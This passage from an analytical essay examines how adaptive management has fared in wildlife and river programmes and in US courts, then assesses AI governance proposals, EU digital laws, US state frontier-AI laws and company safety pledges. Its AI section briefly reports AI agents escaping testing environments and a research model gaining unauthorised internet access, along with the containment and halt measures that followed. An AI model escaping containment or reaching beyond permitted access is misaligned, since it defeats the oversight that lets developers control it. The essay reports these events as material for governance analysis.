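Johnson and Pine want a *decision analyst*, a trusted specialist with no policy agenda, to run the process. Researchers often do this work informally because they want their findings to have influence, and Johnson and Pine warn that the result may be "stealth advocacy". They also want scientists to stop recommending actions, because any recommendation reflects the scientist's own values. An independent analyst would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but would still work for somebody, usually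 the agency, and would still have to decide when the list of objectives is long enough.

Defenders of structured methods can also reply that every decision involves power, and that a table at least makes some of it visible. An official who chooses plan R in private also weighs fish against electricity, but doesn't write down the weights. This reply is fair, but a published table helps only those who know how to challenge it. In the river example, both groups would probably have welcomed the second table because it gave them the same favourite. To discover that the recreation scale had produced their agreement, someone on each side would have needed the original scores and the time and skill to work through them again.

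## How often adaptive management has worked

The duck programme has updated its predictions for three decades, which few other programmes have done. *Appraising Adaptive Management* (Lee, 1999) concluded that the method had so far been more influential as an idea than as a practical way of learning about ecosystems. *Adaptive Management of Natural Resources* (Stankey, Clark and Bormann, 2005), a review for the US Forest Service, called the successful examples "meager". Hardly anyone in the field disputes that successes are rare, but the reviewers who have counted them defined success quite differently.

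### What the reviewers counted

Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, reviewed 20 years of helping agencies plan adaptive programmes for rivers and coasts. Of 25 planning exercises, seven led to fairly large field experiments, but only two of those had adequate controls and enough replication to rule out luck. In two other cases, the planners could not devise a practical experiment. The remaining 16 had either ended without a visible product or were still at the model-building stage.

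Walters (2007), in *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?*, estimated that there had been more than 100 attempts at adaptive management. Most had failed, in the sense that nobody ever carried out an experimental programme.

That test is demanding because Walters uses "adaptive management" and "experimental management" as synonyms. A passive programme, such as the duck programme, might therefore not qualify however carefully its managers compared predictions with results. The 1997 sample is also one adviser's caseload, so it may overstate the failure rate for simpler problems, such as a single agency managing a single forest.

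In *Adaptive management of biological systems*, Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) searched the published literature and found 1,336 relevant articles that used the term "adaptive management" and 316 that featured it prominently. Researchers claimed to be carrying out adaptive management in only 61 articles, which covered 54 separate projects. Half of the projects had numerical results, and 13 compared those results with an underlying model of the system.

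Westgate and colleagues scored the 13 projects on six steps: identifying goals with stakeholders, specifying at least two options, setting up a rigorous way to interpret the system's response, acting, monitoring regularly, and adjusting. Only four met every criterion: the duck programme, the return of the hihi, a bird, to an island in New Zealand, the restoration of sand-mined land in Australia, and the monitoring of British schemes for wildlife on farms.

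| Review | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walters (1997) | Large field experiment took place | 7 of 25 |
| Walters (1997) | The experiment was also well designed | 2 of 25 |
| Walters (2007) | Experimental programme took place | A minority of 100 or more |
| Westgate and colleagues | Published numerical results | 27 of 54 |
| Westgate and colleagues | Compared results with a model | 13 of 54 |
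| Westgate and colleagues | Met all six criteria | 4 of the 13 scored |

The 61 articles in the 2013 review make up less than 5% of the 1,336, but that share is not a success rate, because most of the other articles discussed the method without claiming to use it. The review's abstract says only 13 projects had published monitoring data, but its results section counts 27 with numerical results, 13 of which also used a model.

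The search probably missed some good programmes too, because agencies often publish in technical reports rather than journals. Westgate and colleagues suspect that this is why they found no fisheries projects. Another 58 articles described programmes that were still setting up, nearly as many as the 61 about programmes in progress or complete, so either many programmes had started recently or many never get past setup.

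None of these tests measures whether the animals were better off. The first attempt to reintroduce the hihi failed, yet Westgate and colleagues value the project for what it taught. Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues report in *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management* (2023) that Europe's pink-footed goose population is approaching the target in its adaptive plan, but a population can reach a target without anyone learning why. So well-designed programmes can safely be called rare, but no review supports a single success rate.

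### Why programmes stall

Adaptive management needs funding for monitoring long after a project starts. Walters names a lack of resources for this as one of three main causes of failure, along with officials' unwillingness to admit uncertainty and a shortage of leaders. Only three of the 13 projects that Westgate and colleagues list ran for more than ten years. They found no researcher who blamed the end of a project on the burden of monitoring, but researchers seldom publish accounts of discontinued projects.

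California was legally required to manage its marine reserves adaptively, and stakeholders were closely involved in choosing their locations. But according to Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, there was little commitment to the monitoring that would show which reserves did any good. Monitoring can be cheaper than agencies assume. On lakes in British Columbia, for example, researchers paid fishing lodge owners to record catches. Managers, however, have generally preferred to shrink the experiment rather than risk an unfamiliar way of collecting data.

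Experiments also impose costs on people who can resist them. Nuclear power stations on the Hudson River draw in and kill young fish. Their operators could have coordinated refuelling shutdowns so that these losses rose and fell on a two-year cycle, which would have shown how much the losses affected the adult population. This would have cost several million dollars a year. Environmental groups instead wanted cooling towers, which would have cost up to $1 billion. Walters argued that if the operators faced even a 10% chance of having to build the towers, refusing to experiment had an expected cost of $100 million. But nobody knew the odds, and an experiment might have shown that the stations did more harm than people thought.

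The people who pay for an experiment are often not the ones who benefit, because fish and wildlife populations may take a decade or two to respond fully and the results mostly help later managers. At a discount rate of 3%, a benefit worth $1 million in 20 years is worth about $550,000 today, and less at a higher rate. The main opposition sometimes comes from outside industry. Walters found power companies and shippers fairly flexible, while groups that valued different species fought each other bitterly.

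Even a programme with money needs someone to keep it going. Johnson and Pine say that most successful projects have had a "champion", usually a persistent and trusted person with technical skill. *Rethinking Social Barriers to Effective Adaptive Management* (West, Schultz and Bekessy, 2016) draws on about eleven hours of interviews with one such person, an ecologist referred to as June, who works at an Australian agency that manages several thousand sites. Monitoring there had consisted of "little hobby projects", such as one employee's counts of snakes under logs. June's manager thought that a proper programme would need official approval from the top to survive. The approval never came, and June spent about seven years trying to run the programme without it, part of that time with one colleague. A single case can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a champion needs official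 approval too.

Officials may also have good personal reasons not to experiment or admit uncertainty openly. Agency staff often told Walters that they had to sound certain to keep their credibility with politicians. Fisheries scientists presented estimates with more confidence than the data justified because they expected the industry to push for the highest figure in any range. Johnson and Pine add that managers who change course may quietly be marked down for it at their next performance review. If an agency rewards caution for long enough, cautious people end up running it. Delay is often the safest choice for them, since an experiment brings complaints at once, while a postponed decision may fall to somebody else.

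An agency can avoid most of these costs by calling its work adaptive management without running an experiment. Johnson and Pine call the result "adaptive in name only". Westgate and colleagues report that published researchers rarely misuse the term, although two articles applied it to adjusting the supply of nutrients to crops. They have seen more confusion inside agencies, where misunderstanding the term can make a designed comparison seem unnecessary.

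Some programmes are harder to classify. The Northwest Forest Plan, which began in 1994, covers 24 million acres of federal land in three American states. Its designers set aside ten areas, about 6% of this land, where managers could experiment and test the plan's restrictions. But Westgate and colleagues could not tell from the published sources whether the plan included a rigorous way to interpret the results.

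### Hard science or bad incentives?

One explanation for this is technical. To predict how a dam's releases will affect fish, modellers have to calculate the movement of water over minutes or hours and then model the fish population over decades. They estimate the number of young fish by multiplying the number of eggs by the survival rate at each stage of life, so if they set one rate at twice its true value, the estimate doubles. Old records may not help, as with the lake trout in the Great Lakes, which collapsed after fishing and the sea lamprey, a parasite, had both increased sharply at about the same time. The data can fit models in which either one caused the collapse.

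Walters takes these problems seriously, but argues that if records can't separate two causes, more detailed models built on the same records won't either, so managers need an experiment. In seven of the 25 cases, agencies kept paying for data and bigger models instead. At one workshop, an agency's representative described the models as "toy models" that "real models" would eventually replace. More research suited both the scientists who wanted the grants and the officials who preferred not to decide yet.

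Johnson and Pine make the stronger claim that failure is a predictable result of how institutions are built and what they reward. On this view, officials who avoid experiments are responding sensibly to their situation, not acting out of ignorance or bad faith, and better models will not change that situation.

The newest count is compatible with this, although it classifies obstacles differently. Månsson and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on wildlife and attributed 73% of the obstacles that had empirical support to the process of adaptive management itself, 14% to governance and 13% to the ecosystem. Their "process" category includes staff shortages, poor leadership and an agency's culture, all of which Johnson and Pine would call institutional. The percentages also reflect how often papers mention an obstacle, not how many programmes it stopped.

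Walters's figures are more helpful. Planners failed to find a practical experiment in only two of the 25 cases, so most of the programmes that stalled did so for some other reason. The experiments that went ahead were mainly in places with one lead agency and a few dedicated people. Planning floundered where several agencies had overlapping powers, as in the Florida Everglades and the Columbia River basin. The incentive and technical explanations both predict much the same pattern, because those are also very large and complicated ecosystems. A fair test would compare similar ecosystems under different institutions. Johnson and Pine argue from experience and earlier literature, and do not offer such a test.

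Better incentives would not make every programme work. Some endangered species have too few populations for scientists to try different treatments on different groups. For Pacific halibut, the decisive experiment would have meant fishing heavily while the stock was declining, which could have been ruinous. West and colleagues also doubt that the science can be separated from its social setting, as the word "barriers" implies it can. June had to satisfy scientific standards, public accountability and corporate demands for efficiency in the same monitoring plan, and choosing what to measure was part of negotiating between them.

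Still, the institutional explanation seems better for programmes that stalled after scientists had found a workable experiment, while the technical explanation fits best where no workable experiment existed.

### Floods in the Grand Canyon

The Glen Canyon Dam, in northern Arizona, controls the flow of the Colorado River into the Grand Canyon. The dam ended the river's seasonal floods, and non-native plants spread along banks that the floods used to scour. In 1996 the dam's managers released a deliberate flood. Walters wrote the following year that some results had been visible within days or weeks, as the water moved sediment and built beaches. Walters also hoped the publicity would persuade other officials that they could gain from dealing openly with uncertainty.

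Managing the river for wildlife was harder than restoring beaches, because fish respond much more slowly and people disagreed about which animals to favor. Songbirds had thrived on the insects in the new vegetation, and peregrine falcons had become abundant. Anglers valued the rainbow trout. Restoring regular spring floods might help endangered native fish at the expense of some or all of these animals, and it would cost several million dollars a year in lost electricity. Walters feared that officials would compromise on small floods, which might restore beaches for boaters but do nothing for native fish if those fish need large floods.

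The floods are also difficult to interpret. Westgate and colleagues point out that the canyon has one main treatment, the release of water, and one place to apply it. Scientists had no similar canyon without a flood in 1996 for comparison, so they have to use rival models to predict what would have happened otherwise, and see which best explains the changes that followed. Walters did not consider this a fatal weakness, because even an untreated comparison site only provides a prediction of what the treated site would have done without treatment. But the conclusions depend more on the models than they would in an experiment with many rivers.

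The recent problem is smallmouth bass, a predatory fish not native to the river. Lake Powell, the reservoir behind the dam, has fallen and its water has warmed, so more non-native fish are likely to pass through the dam. Nobody knows how well bass would breed below the dam, how many native fish they would eat, how much the temperature and murkiness of the water would limit them, or which control measures would work. Johnson and Pine write that institutions in such a situation may want one authoritative forecast of how bad the invasion will be and which action will solve it. Officials can cite a single forecast if things go wrong, which moves some of the risk onto the scientists who made it.

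Johnson and Pine would prefer managers to use rival hypotheses and triggers here too. For example, managers could predict how many young bass they would catch if cold water prevents breeding and how many if it does not, and decide in advance what size of catch would lead them to change the releases.

Wanting a quick answer is reasonable, though, because if bass become established, removing them may be impossible. Managers can't wait several years to find out which hypothesis is right, so they will have to act on their best guess to keep the bass out. They can still write down the rival predictions, which takes very little effort and would let them find out sooner if the guess was wrong.

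### Adaptive management in court

Adaptive management may conflict with American administrative law, which generally expects an agency to propose a decision, hear public comments and then settle the matter, after which opponents can challenge it in court. Ruhl (2005), in *Regulation by Adaptive Management*, asked whether agencies could regulate adaptively at all under these rules. Ruhl's main example was the habitat conservation plan, which a landowner prepares to get a permit for activities that may harm a protected species. If the government can revise the conditions later, the landowner doesn't know what the permit will require, and the public can't comment on conditions that haven't been written.

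Legal scholars disagree about whether legal requirements should be relaxed to allow adaptive management. *Nature or Nuture* (Houck, 2010) summarises the views of two law professors. Ruhl thinks it unrealistic to expect a flawless plan for a complex ecosystem at the outset, and sees existing legal requirements as a handicap. Bruce Pardy fears that managers who are free of those requirements can make adaptive management mean anything they like.

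Court decisions give some support to both. *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (Ruhl and Fischman, 2010) was the first comprehensive review of the American cases. Judges often endorsed the theory enthusiastically but were unimpressed by how agencies applied it. Ruhl and Fischman call much of what reached the courts "a/m-lite", a watered-down version closer to improvised contingency planning than to planned learning.

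Large-scale plans survived more often than small ones. Agencies also did well when they studied a whole region first and then linked a shorter study of each site to it, because adaptive management could reduce the need for supplementary studies. But no procedure could replace evidence that a plan would meet the legal standard. If a statute forbids an agency to endanger a species, the agency cannot just promise to watch closely and respond, but has to show that its plan will protect the species.

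Vague promises therefore weaken a plan legally as well as scientifically. Courts tended to uphold plans with specific monitoring, thresholds at which the agency must consider particular actions, and measures it will take if a threshold is reached, according to an Environmental Defense Fund memo on the case law (EDF, 2018). With a threshold in the plan, a judge can assess whether the promised change would be enough, and later whether the managers made it. But if managers may adjust a dam's releases "as needed", as at Harris, a judge can't tell when they would have to act.

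Fischman and Ruhl (2016), in *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, report that courts have overturned some of the "lite" plans and insisted on more rigorous analysis, so that the promised learning is reasonably likely to happen. But the law gives agencies considerable discretion, which limits how far judges can intervene. They also still see a mismatch between the flexibility managers need and the law's aims of transparency, public participation and finality. Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, think administrative law itself should change to accommodate the method.

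Rigid law has drawbacks. The barnacle goose recovered so well under legal protection that it is now the most abundant goose in Europe, but according to Månsson and colleagues, that protection makes it impossible to set a goal of reducing the population. Yet hunters are allowed to shoot much less common species.

Ruhl and Fischman don't expect Congress to provide the money or the clearer standards that the full method would need, so they advise agencies to make the best of the diluted version, a/m-lite. They think it can be effective and survive in court if agencies commit to substantive standards, deal with contentious stakeholders and stop using the method to escape procedural duties. Johnson and Pine are less forgiving. They think programmes that are adaptive only in name waste money and, when they fail, discredit the real ones. The two positions still overlap, since a modest plan with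 a clear trigger could satisfy Ruhl and Fischman and would include one of the things that Johnson and Pine find missing.

But a trigger also gives an agency's opponents something to enforce, so an official who wants to avoid blame has good reason to write "as needed" instead of a number. Judges can counter that incentive by striking down plans that leave the number out, and agencies may need such outside pressure. Walters observed in 1997 that the pressure for adaptive management was coming largely from outside the agencies, through lawsuits and legislation.

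## Proposals to govern AI by adaptive management

People who write rules for AI also have to choose between fixing triggers in advance and promising to adjust as needed. The scholars who recommend adaptive methods to them disagree about which is better.

Legal scholars Noam Kolt and Michal Shur-Ofry and mathematician Reuven Cohen cite adaptive management in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They argue that because AI behaves like a complex system, regulators should treat rules for AI as processes that respond to new information while preserving society's overarching goals.

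Their first example is training. As developers add data and computing power, a model's average error in predicting text falls along a fairly smooth curve, but its practical abilities are much harder to forecast. OpenAI's GPT-3, built in 2020, had much the same design as earlier models but was larger, and it could learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Kolt and colleagues compare such jumps in ability to water freezing at a certain temperature.

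They also describe risks from feedback and cascading failures. An algorithm that predicts house prices can influence what buyers pay, and those prices then shape its next predictions. A defect in one widely used model can appear in every product built on it. If an AI system ran the water supply that cools a data centre, its failure could spread to whatever depends on that data centre. They expect the risks to be less severe where an AI system has few connections to anything else.

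This is a good argument for watching AI closely, but it is a problem for adaptive management in the strict sense. If new abilities emerge without warning, regulators will struggle to write the rival predictions that strict adaptive management needs. Kolt and colleagues do not ask regulators for these predictions, because they borrow the method's repeated revision but leave out its hypotheses.

### The case for acting early

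Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken with time even as knowledge improves, whereas adaptive managers usually expect later decisions to be better because they will know more by then. For example, closing a border does the most good before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The closure achieves little once the disease is everywhere, even though officials then know a great deal.

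Their first principle is therefore that regulators should have the means to act early and at scale. For a trading tool that thousands of firms use, human checks may be too slow, and automated oversight may be necessary despite its risks. The second is the adaptive one. The third is that regulators should accept a lower standard of evidence when a risk could spread quickly. For example, they might tighten a safety standard after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, without waiting for the final report.

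The economic argument for early safeguards is that their costs often accumulate at a steady rate, while the damage from delay multiplies. In a hypothetical case, regulators think there is a 10% chance that a trading tool has a serious fault. If it does, the damage will be $1 million in the first month and will double every month. Guardrails would prevent all the damage and cost $2 million a month. The regulators can impose them now or wait until they know whether the fault is real.

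| Months until regulators know | Cost of guardrails | Expected damage, doubling monthly | Expected damage, steady at $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6 million | $0.7 million | $0.3 million |
| 6 | $12 million | $6.3 million | $0.6 million |
| 9 | $18 million | $51.1 million | $0.9 million |
| 12 | $24 million | $409.5 million | $1.2 million |

Waiting is better if the investigation will finish within six months. If it will take nine, adding the guardrails is much better, even though the fault probably isn't there. If the damage stays steady, waiting is always better. The argument therefore works only for risks that grow fast compared with the time it takes to investigate them, and Kolt and colleagues limit it to those. They do not estimate the growth rate for any real AI system, and say that future work will have to examine particular settings.

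Like a precautionary ban, early action can interfere with learning. Regulators could leave some firms without guardrails for comparison, but those firms would put everyone else at risk if a fault can spread between firms.

An article in Lawfare draws the opposite lesson from uncertainty, urging legislators to resist hasty laws, limit the duration of any they pass, and consider that doing nothing may be best. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reply to this general view in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026). They compare waiting to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. But they are also wary of confident early rules. In the first days of steam trains, they write, authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the exploding boilers.

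Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser think the dilemma is false because legislators get more than one attempt. This is true of most rules, but less so where the harm is irreversible. An expiry date in a law guarantees a second decision, but neither it nor a review clause guarantees that legislators will have the evidence to make a better one.

### Open powers or fixed triggers

Prominent AI frameworks can already be revised. Besides the American risk framework, which is described in its own text as a living document, Kolt and colleagues list three others. China issued its 2023 rules on generative AI as interim measures. President Biden's 2023 executive order left much to agencies' discretion, and a later president could revoke it, as President Trump did in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act is hard to amend as a whole, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can change certain provisions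 through secondary legislation, and technical standards and a code of practice can also change.

The executive order shows why being easy to change isn't enough. It was revoked within 15 months, after an election, and the decision did not depend on any finding about whether its reporting requirements had worked.

None of these mechanisms specifies what information should lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues note, for instance, that it is unclear what the EU would need to learn before adding a system to its list of high-risk uses or removing one from it. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, because even detailed rules will miss some contingencies, and an open standard lets a regulator respond to dangers the drafters did not foresee.

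An open standard suits surprises, but many developments are foreseeable. For those, an open standard makes it impossible to say when the regulator has failed to act, which is the weakness American judges found in vague management plans. A regulator could publish a short list of results that oblige it to respond, and keep a general power for everything else. The list would also protect regulated companies, because they could see which results would bring stricter rules.

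Fabio Correa Xavier's *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) comes closest to adaptive management. It proposes that ministries, courts and other public bodies set "if-then" triggers in advance. If certain capabilities, patterns of incidents or signs of misuse appear, tighter access, independent review, more human oversight or suspension should follow automatically. Institutions would also review their arrangements and any near misses every three or six months, and would design the arrangements to remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or speeds up.

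Xavier leaves institutions to set the numbers. A court that uses AI to summarise case files might set a trigger that if more than two in a hundred sampled summaries omit one side's argument, clerks will read every file themselves until the rate falls. "Enhanced oversight where incidents increase" would not count as a trigger, because the court could always decide that they had not increased enough. Xavier acknowledges having no original test of the framework, so the claim that it is better than looser schemes still rests on reasoning.

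### Adaptive regulation as the default

Other proposals are adaptive in a broader sense. In an early one, *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) define adaptive governance as faster and more dynamic than traditional governance, with more participants. They take the idea from environmental governance and add principles from agile software development, arguing that rules for software should develop the way software does.

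They propose committees inside government, where outside experts would join permanent officials who work on AI to review technical progress. The first version of a law could schedule its own revisions and provide a shorter procedure for adopting the committees' recommendations. Companies would have to register AI incidents in a central database. Governments could start with a few pilot measures, and might require about 3% of AI investment to go to governance and safety.

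Reuel and Undheim acknowledge that fast revision may leave loopholes and crowd out careful analysis, that businesses may not know which rules to prepare for, and that industry may capture the process. They suggest outside review boards, fixed periods for deeper study, trials in controlled settings and published timetables. Most of these remedies slow revision, which may be sensible but reduces the advantage they claim for adaptive governance over traditional governance.

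Their scheme is also unclear about who decides. They treat government, industry, academia, civil society and citizens as equally important by default, and describe government as a facilitator and convenor, "not as the ultimate judge", but they hold governments accountable for AI safety. Johnson and Pine, who wanted stakeholders in wildlife programmes to be strictly advisory, warned about this combination. A government that shares a decision with four other groups but is the only one accountable for it has reason to avoid any experiment that might go wrong.

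*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (George Washington University, September 2026) proposes adaptive regulation as the default for every emerging technology. It identifies four common features of such technologies: little information at first, repeated change, the possibility of extreme outcomes, and reactions to the regulation itself. Periodic review and updating are meant to deal with the first two. For the third, it advises regulators to specify the extreme outcome they have in mind and use scenarios to imagine it before it happens. For the fourth, it advises them to plan to cope with harms as well as prevent them.

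A company may reorganise itself around a rule, which a mallard cannot do in response to hunting regulations. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) describes firms that divide systems into modules to stay below regulatory thresholds or spread functions across jurisdictions. Reuel and Undheim expect similar behaviour where a law regulates models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. If developers respond by keeping models below the threshold, a regulator could mistake the smaller number of models above it for a fall in risk.

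Making adaptive regulation the default also reverses the burden of proof that Johnson and Pine wanted. They would make an agency show that a problem passes seven tests before calling a programme adaptive. Under a default, regulators would adopt the method unless someone gave a reason not to. This default is reasonable if "adaptive" means only that someone will review the rule later, but much harder to defend if it means testing rival predictions, because many AI problems may lack measurable objectives or usable monitoring.

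Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser think the main obstacle is institutional. Rules are hard to agree on, so the people who agreed on them are reluctant to reopen them, even when evidence suggests they should. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want regulators to gather evidence throughout the life of a rule and to "learn how to learn", improving their methods of learning as well as their rules. This resembles the periodic review that Williams and Brown recommended for the duck programme. Duck managers could check their methods against decades of counts, but AI regulators would first have to decide what to measure.

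*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), an OECD blog post by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, presents the *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers developed with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The post appeared on 4 December, after AI agents from several leading companies had escaped their testing environments. It notes that policymakers may know that AI can help with certain cyberattacks without being able to estimate how many more attacks an economy will suffer. The guide therefore relies less on prediction and advises governments to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and preserve the capacity to adapt.

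A hospital that can return to paper records for a week is safer whichever forecast of AI failures is right. Keeping such a fallback is close to robust decision making, and people would learn just as little from it about which forecast is right. It would suit surprises that nobody can write a trigger for, and it could also make experiments safer by limiting the harm if one fails.

### What the EU's laws allow

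The most detailed evidence on whether digital laws can adapt comes from the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel. His *Adaptive Regulation* (2026) examines the eight main EU laws on the digital economy from 2022 to 2024, including the AI Act, the Digital Services Act on online platforms and the Chips Act on semiconductors. Schrepel assessed each law against 14 criteria. Three concern monitoring, such as whether regulators must collect data on a law's effects, and three concern what prompts a revision. Four cover which parts of the law can change and by what procedure, and four cover who proposes changes, whom they consult and whether they assess the consequences first.

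A short version, Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, gives the main results:

| Feature | How many of the eight laws have it |
|---|---|
| A duty to collect data on some of the law's effects | About three-quarters |
| Real-time monitoring | One, for very large platforms only |
| Machine-readable reporting | Two |
| Concrete indicators for assessing the law | Two |
| A formal right for anyone but the Commission to start a revision | None |

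Almost all the laws schedule reviews, typically every three to five years, but six use phrases such as "where appropriate" that make any response discretionary. Schrepel concludes that the EU has built mechanisms to detect problems but none that automatically trigger a response.

The AI Act does better than most. It requires yearly reviews of its lists of prohibited and high-risk uses, and its board of national representatives can recommend amendments. It also lists developments that should prompt a wider revision, such as technological change and new effects on health or fundamental rights. Schrepel objects that the Commission may propose revisions on these grounds but does not have to. The Act's wording is a little stronger, because the Commission "shall, if necessary" submit proposals. But the Commission decides what is necessary, so the practical difference is small.

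The history of the Act supports the criticism. The Commission's 2021 draft assigned risk levels to AI systems by purpose, such as education or law enforcement. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could help with a diagnosis, write a poem or produce computer code, so it did not fit into a single category. Parliament responded by adding a separate chapter for general-purpose models. This was double-loop learning, but Schrepel points out that legislators could do it only because the Act had not yet passed.

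The study is limited because Schrepel scored the text of the laws rather than what regulators did with them, and many of the scheduled reviews had yet to take place. A regulator with weak formal powers may still learn well, and the study doesn't test whether laws with more of the 14 features achieve better results. Schrepel calls yearly reviews glacial, but the duck programme learned from one count a year. Regulators would learn little from a continuous stream of data from AI companies if they had made no predictions to compare it with.

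The Commission can also move quickly when it wants to. In autumn 2025 it announced that it would revise the AI Act before the Act was fully in force. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that commentators saw American pressure behind the decision, while civil society groups feared losing protections they had fought for. It troubled Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser that both sides were so certain they were right. The episode suggests that the Commission lacks the power to revise rules less than it lacks an obligation to revise them for reasons stated beforehand.

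Schrepel proposes keeping fundamental principles stable while letting technical rules change faster, and giving regulators continuous data. He would also let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups force a review when a predetermined threshold is reached. This last proposal would do most to bring EU law closer to adaptive management, because a body that may prefer to avoid a review would no longer decide whether to hold one. It could also overwhelm the Commission with reviews. Schrepel recognises that rules which change too easily also threaten legal certainty and make arbitrary enforcement more likely.

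### State laws as monitoring

American states have started to collect the information that such reviews would need. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe three laws for companies that develop the most advanced, or "frontier", models:

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
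| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, and an independent audit every year from 2028 |

These laws meet the monitoring part of the definition. They produce regular records that governments did not have before, and the Illinois audits should help to show whether developers follow their frameworks. But nobody has made predictions to test against the records. Suppose New York receives 10 incident reports in the first year and 25 in the second. Models may have become more dangerous, companies may have become more honest, or more people may be using the same models. Each explanation calls for a different response. To tell them apart, the state would need to record how widely each model was used and have auditors estimate how many incidents went unreported, much as the Harris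 Dam scientists allowed for fish that their crews failed to detect.

The differences between the states make a poor experiment because they generally leave no untreated group. Foresters at Five Rivers could thin one plantation and leave the next alone, but an AI developer generally offers the same model in Los Angeles, New York and Chicago. If an Illinois audit leads it to fix a fault, Californians benefit too. States can still compare procedures. They could find out, for example, whether reports filed within 72 hours contain enough information to be useful or whether the better ones take 15 days.

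California's law, SB 53, goes furthest towards linking results to action. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow, and any criteria that trigger an update of the framework. The law thus requires something like a trigger, but each company chooses its own and can change it later. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

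SB 53's threshold for frontier models shows why the law needs regular review. It counts a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. Reuel and Undheim warned in 2024, when discussing a similar EU threshold, that better algorithms might produce advanced capabilities with less computation. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The law can therefore miss some of the most capable models, which it was written to cover. From 2027, SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature can ignore the advice.

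These laws may not last long enough for anyone to learn much from them. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser note that President Trump issued an executive order intended to pre-empt state regulation of AI in the name of national competitiveness. If that effort succeeded, it would end the monitoring before the first Illinois audit.

### Pauses and pledges

AI companies can change course much faster than legislatures. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which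 are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

The new rules came after the incident, which suggests that the pause was a change of policy after the fact. It was still a costly response to a monitoring result, and most wildlife agencies have never done anything as abrupt. To count as a triggered response, the pause would have had to follow a rule, set before the incident, that training stops when a model gains unauthorised access to the internet. The rule would also have had to state the conditions for restarting. Without those conditions, outsiders can't tell whether 11 days was long enough to solve the problem or only as long as the company could tolerate.

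The new arrangements are easier to test. OpenAI has its strongest models continually try to break the containment, so each attempt tests the prediction that the containment will hold. This is progress towards adaptive management. The 35-second switch is also valuable, but it only determines how fast a halt takes effect and doesn't specify which results will lead someone to order one.

Anthropic went in the other direction, from a prior rule to a looser one. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause if its ability to build more powerful models outran its ability to make them safe. The policy tied levels of capability to safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the stricter protections for one of those levels to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help to someone making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. This is much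 like a trigger in the management of dams or duck populations. It also came with a useful rule for uncertainty, which is to treat a model as above the threshold if tests cannot show that it is below.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe, and said that governments had acted more slowly on AI safety than it had hoped. Critics see the company as releasing itself from a promise as it became harder to keep. A statement that the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included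 both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development, so they probably didn't all want the commitments restored.

The dispute rests on two predictions about what would happen if one company paused alone. The pause might let less careful rivals take the lead, or it might persuade some of them, or a government, to slow down as well. Nobody has tested either prediction, because Anthropic never paused under the pledge. The company had new evidence about how its rivals and governments were behaving, so dropping the pledge may have been double-loop learning. But it had not said in 2023 what behaviour by others would release it from the pledge, so the public cannot tell whether the company learned from that evidence or used it as an excuse.

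OpenAI's 2025 framework said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This at least tells outsiders which event to watch for, although "might" leaves the decision with OpenAI. It also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a competitor, and a company under commercial pressure is not the best judge of whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable.

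A developer could publish a firmer pledge to pause, naming the capability and the rival behaviour it depends on and the outside body that would decide whether both had occurred. California's SB 53 does not require this. It holds a company to its published promises only until the company publishes different ones, and a company is most likely to rewrite a pledge to pause when the pledge would take effect.

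## Proposals to align AI systems by repeated revision with stakeholders

Safety frameworks like those of Anthropic and OpenAI cover when a company may build or release a model. The company must also decide what to train the model to do and whose wishes should count. Nobody appears to have applied the term "adaptive management" to these decisions. The nearest use is by Chapman and colleagues, who want to apply reinforcement learning to wildlife management rather than adaptive management to AI.

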